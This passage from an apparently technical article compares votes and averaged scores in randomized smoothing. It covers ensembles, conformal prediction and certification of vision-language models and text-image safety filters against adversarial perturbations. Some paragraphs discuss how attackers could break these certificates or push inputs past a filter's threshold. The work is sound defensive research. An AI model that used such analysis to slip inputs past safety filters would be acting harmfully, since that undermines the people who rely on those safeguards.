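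One noisy copy is enough if the guarantee also averages over the noise. In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) score a single noisy copy of each calibration and test input and calibrate for a higher coverage than they need. To keep 90% coverage under changes of length σ/2, they would calibrate at 96.3%, because Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.963) − 1/2) is 0.90. The resulting prediction sets are about as small as those BinCP produces with 70 to 110 copies. An attacker who knew the noise in advance could break this guarantee, so the noise has to be fresh and secret. The 2026 test by Zargarbashi and colleagues uses the same idea, with many noisy copies during calibration and one at deployment.

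Like that test, conformal sets are guaranteed only on average over images, so sets with 90% coverage overall may still fail almost every time on some rare kind of image.

### Reducing the variance before the cut

Reducing a score's variance before applying the threshold puts its mean more standard deviations from the threshold, so the vote varies less. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) reduce the variance by training several networks that differ only in their random seed. They average the networks' logits for each noisy copy of the input, and the class with the largest average gets the vote.

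Let each network's lead over the rival class have variance v across noisy copies, and let the leads of any two networks have covariance ζv, where ζ is their correlation. The variance of a sum of k leads contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances. Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average:

(kv + k(k − 1)ζv)/k² = v × (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k.

Averaging ten networks cuts the variance to a tenth of a single network's when ζ = 0 and does not reduce it when ζ = 1. For any other value, the ratio of the average's variance to a single network's approaches ζ as the number of networks, k, grows.

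If there are two classes and the lead is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the vote share is Φ(μ/s) and the radius is σμ/s. Averaging leaves μ unchanged if the networks are equally good, so it divides the radius by the square root of the variance ratio. The next table assumes ζ = 0.5 and a single network that gives the class 70% of the votes.

| Networks | Variance ratio | Vote share | Exact radius |
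|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.52σ |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.64σ |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.71σ |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.74σ |

The effect works in both directions. A class that trails on average loses votes, from 30% with one network to 24% with ten.

Averaging softmax scores across networks doesn't change the exact radius if the networks have equal averages over the noise. If we average the scores of ten networks and then average over the noise, we get the mean of the ten separate averages. The variance still falls, so we need fewer samples, but without a threshold the lower variance doesn't raise the mean.

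Extra noisy copies of the input are no substitute for extra networks, because they only bring the estimated vote share closer to its true value. In a model that Horváth and colleagues fitted to one CIFAR-10 image, using 50 networks instead of one raised the expected certified radius by 191%. Giving the single network 50 times as many copies, which takes the same computation, raised it by 28%.

The gains on whole datasets are smaller. The next table gives the average certified radius for the same network design trained in three ways: with noise only, with a penalty for inconsistent answers on noisy copies, and with Salman and colleagues' adversarial training. Misclassified images count as a radius of zero.

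| Dataset and ensemble | Training | One network | Ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 networks, σ = 0.5 | Noise only | 0.535 | 0.648 | 21% |
| | Consistency | 0.708 | 0.756 | 7% |
| | Adversarial | 0.707 | 0.730 | 3% |
| ImageNet, 3 networks, σ = 1 | Noise only | 0.875 | 0.968 | 11% |
| | Consistency | 1.022 | 1.108 | 8% |
| | Adversarial | 1.011 | 1.065 | 5% |

Horváth and colleagues summarize their gains as 5% to 21%, although one gain is only 3%. Ensembles help most when the training method steadies the network least, as one would expect if ensembles work by reducing variance.

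*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) criticizes this way of scoring. One weakness is that a tiny improvement in the vote share on an easy image can outweigh a large one on a hard image. The ensemble gains also appear in other measures. The share of CIFAR-10 images certified at a radius of 0.75 rose from 32.4% to 40.0% with noise-only training and from 41.2% to 42.6% with adversarial training.

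Ten networks take ten times as much computation to run as one, but one can skip the other eight when the first two agree on a copy. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, this shortcut kept 81% of the gain and made certification about three times as fast. Smaller networks can also reduce the computation. Under noise-only training, three 20-layer networks outperformed one 110-layer network, and together they had 47% of its parameters.

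Another drawback of ensembles is the computation needed to train them. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) attributes the same reduction in variance to ensembles, but proposes a self-ensemble to avoid retraining. Horváth and colleagues had already shown that existing networks can be combined, with ensembles of denoisers and classifiers improving on their best member by up to 17%.

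### Models that return only labels or text

A model that writes text gives no single score for the meaning of its answer. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, certify such models by using another model, which they call an oracle, to sort the answers into classes. They add noise to the image in a prompt, collect one answer for each noisy copy and have the oracle label each answer as harmful or harmless. The labels count as votes in the ordinary formula. For open questions, the oracle can instead group answers that mean the same thing.

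The oracle makes mistakes. If it mislabels each answer with probability ε in either direction, a true share p appears as q = ε + p(1 − 2ε), so

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

With an error rate ε of 0.05, an observed share of 0.90 corresponds to a true share of 0.944. Random errors pull the observed share towards 1/2, so any observed share above 1/2 is a safe lower bound on the true share as long as ε is below 1/2. Correcting the share for these errors is safe only if one knows ε exactly. The correction grows with ε, so using an upper limit on ε would overstate the radius.

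Both results also assume that the oracle errs equally often in each direction. Suppose it labels 20% of harmful answers as harmless but never makes the opposite mistake. A model with only 45% harmless answers would appear to have 56%, and its certificate would be false. The certificate would still hold for the oracle's verdicts, but that is a weaker guarantee.

Seferis and colleagues tested an open vision-language model, LLaVA 1.6, on images that accompany harmful requests, with σ = 0.5. They present 100 copies as enough for a good certificate. The average radius from 100 copies was about 60% of the radius from 1,000 copies and half the radius from 10,000. Unanimous votes would give similar fractions, since 100, 1,000 and 10,000 unanimous votes certify 1.50σ, 2.46σ and 3.20σ. Halving the radius is a considerable loss, but using fewer copies also saves considerable time. Certification took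 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and about 38 seconds with 1,000. The guarantee covers changes to the image but not to the text.

The difference between votes and scores partly disappears for the many language models that choose their words at random. Such a model's vote on each noisy image is a biased coin toss, so the votes have the same mean as the model's hidden probabilities but more variance. The exact certificate is therefore the same as the one from averaging those probabilities.

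For changes to text, votes can give a stronger exact certificate than scores. Noise on text replaces or masks words at random, so each possible noisy text has its own probability. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the worst case as a knapsack problem, in which the attacker makes up the class's observed share from the noisy texts with the lowest total probability after the attack. With scores, the attacker can include part of a noisy text, but with votes the attacker must include all of it or none.

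Keeping the threshold can give a stronger certificate because votes can only be 0 or 1, while scores can also take values in between. Suppose three noisy texts have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before the attack and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 after it, and the class averages exactly 0.7 before the attack. A score could be 1 on the first text, 2/3 on the second and 0 on the third, and its average would fall to 0.4. Votes can average 0.7 only if they are 1 on the first and third texts and 0 on the second, and that average stays at 0.7 after the attack. A real vocabulary gives so many noisy texts that votes can come very close to any average, so the gain from keeping the threshold is probably small. There is no gain if the input also includes an image with Gaussian noise, because the worst-case score then only takes the values 0 and 1.

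### The threshold of a safety classifier

The final decision has a threshold too, and it need not be a majority. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certify a filter that labels a combination of text and image as safe or unsafe. They add noise to both parts and call the input unsafe if the share of noisy copies labelled unsafe exceeds a threshold τ. For changes to the image alone, the radius of an "unsafe" answer is

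σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)),

where p is the share of copies flagged as unsafe. At τ = 1/2 this is the usual one-class radius. They set τ to 0.000046, a value they take from Chen and colleagues, which adds 3.91σ to every radius.

The number appears to come from a sample size. It equals 1 − 0.01^(1/100,000), so if the true share is exactly τ, a run of 100,000 copies has a 99% chance of containing at least one flagged copy. The experiments used only 10,000 copies, which lowers that chance to 37%. A filter running 10,000 copies on an input at the edge of its certified radius could therefore easily produce no flagged copies.

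Delattre, Wu and colleagues call the low threshold conservative. That describes the filter, which raises an alarm on very slight evidence, but not the certificate, which becomes easier to obtain as τ falls. Lowering τ also makes the filter flag more harmless inputs, as the table shows. The table's last column uses a confidence bound with α = 0.001, and the other two assume that the share is known exactly.

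| Threshold τ | "Unsafe", 1% of copies flagged | "Unsafe", 50% flagged | "Safe", none of 100,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | – | 0 | 3.81σ |
| 0.1 | – | 1.28σ | 2.53σ |
| 0.01 | 0 | 2.33σ | 1.49σ |
| 0.000046 | 1.58σ | 3.91σ | – |

At the lowest threshold, an input gets a sizeable certificate for "unsafe" if 1% of its copies are flagged, but it cannot get a certificate for "safe" even if none of 100,000 copies are flagged.

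The reported radii depend heavily on the threshold. For memes that are unsafe only when their text and image are combined, the average image radius was 3.99 when noise was added to the image alone. The joint certificate, which also allows one added word fragment, gave 3.76. The experiments used two noise levels, and the 3.99 must come from σ = 1 because the radius at σ = 0.5 cannot exceed 3.61. The threshold therefore accounts for 3.91 of the 3.99, which suggests that the filter typically flagged only about half the noisy copies.

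An attack at the certified limits left about 74% of the copies labelled safe. This is far below the 99.995% needed to break the certificate, but a majority vote would have let these inputs through. A low threshold is reasonable if missing an unsafe input is much worse than a false alarm. One should then choose it by measuring how many harmless inputs it would block, much as BinCP sets its threshold on calibration data.

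### Conditions that favour votes or scores

| | Votes | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern across noisy copies | Nearly unanimous, with modest scores | Divided, with confident wins and narrow losses |
| Spread of the scores | Mostly steady, with rare extremes | Wide and even |
| Copies per input | A few hundred | 10,000 or more |
| Threshold on each copy | Tunable on calibration data | Not needed |
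| What the model returns | Labels, text or unbounded scores | Scores with known limits |
| What is known or available | Several networks to average before the cut | A small, proven Lipschitz constant |
| What the user wants guaranteed | The answer | The level of the average score |
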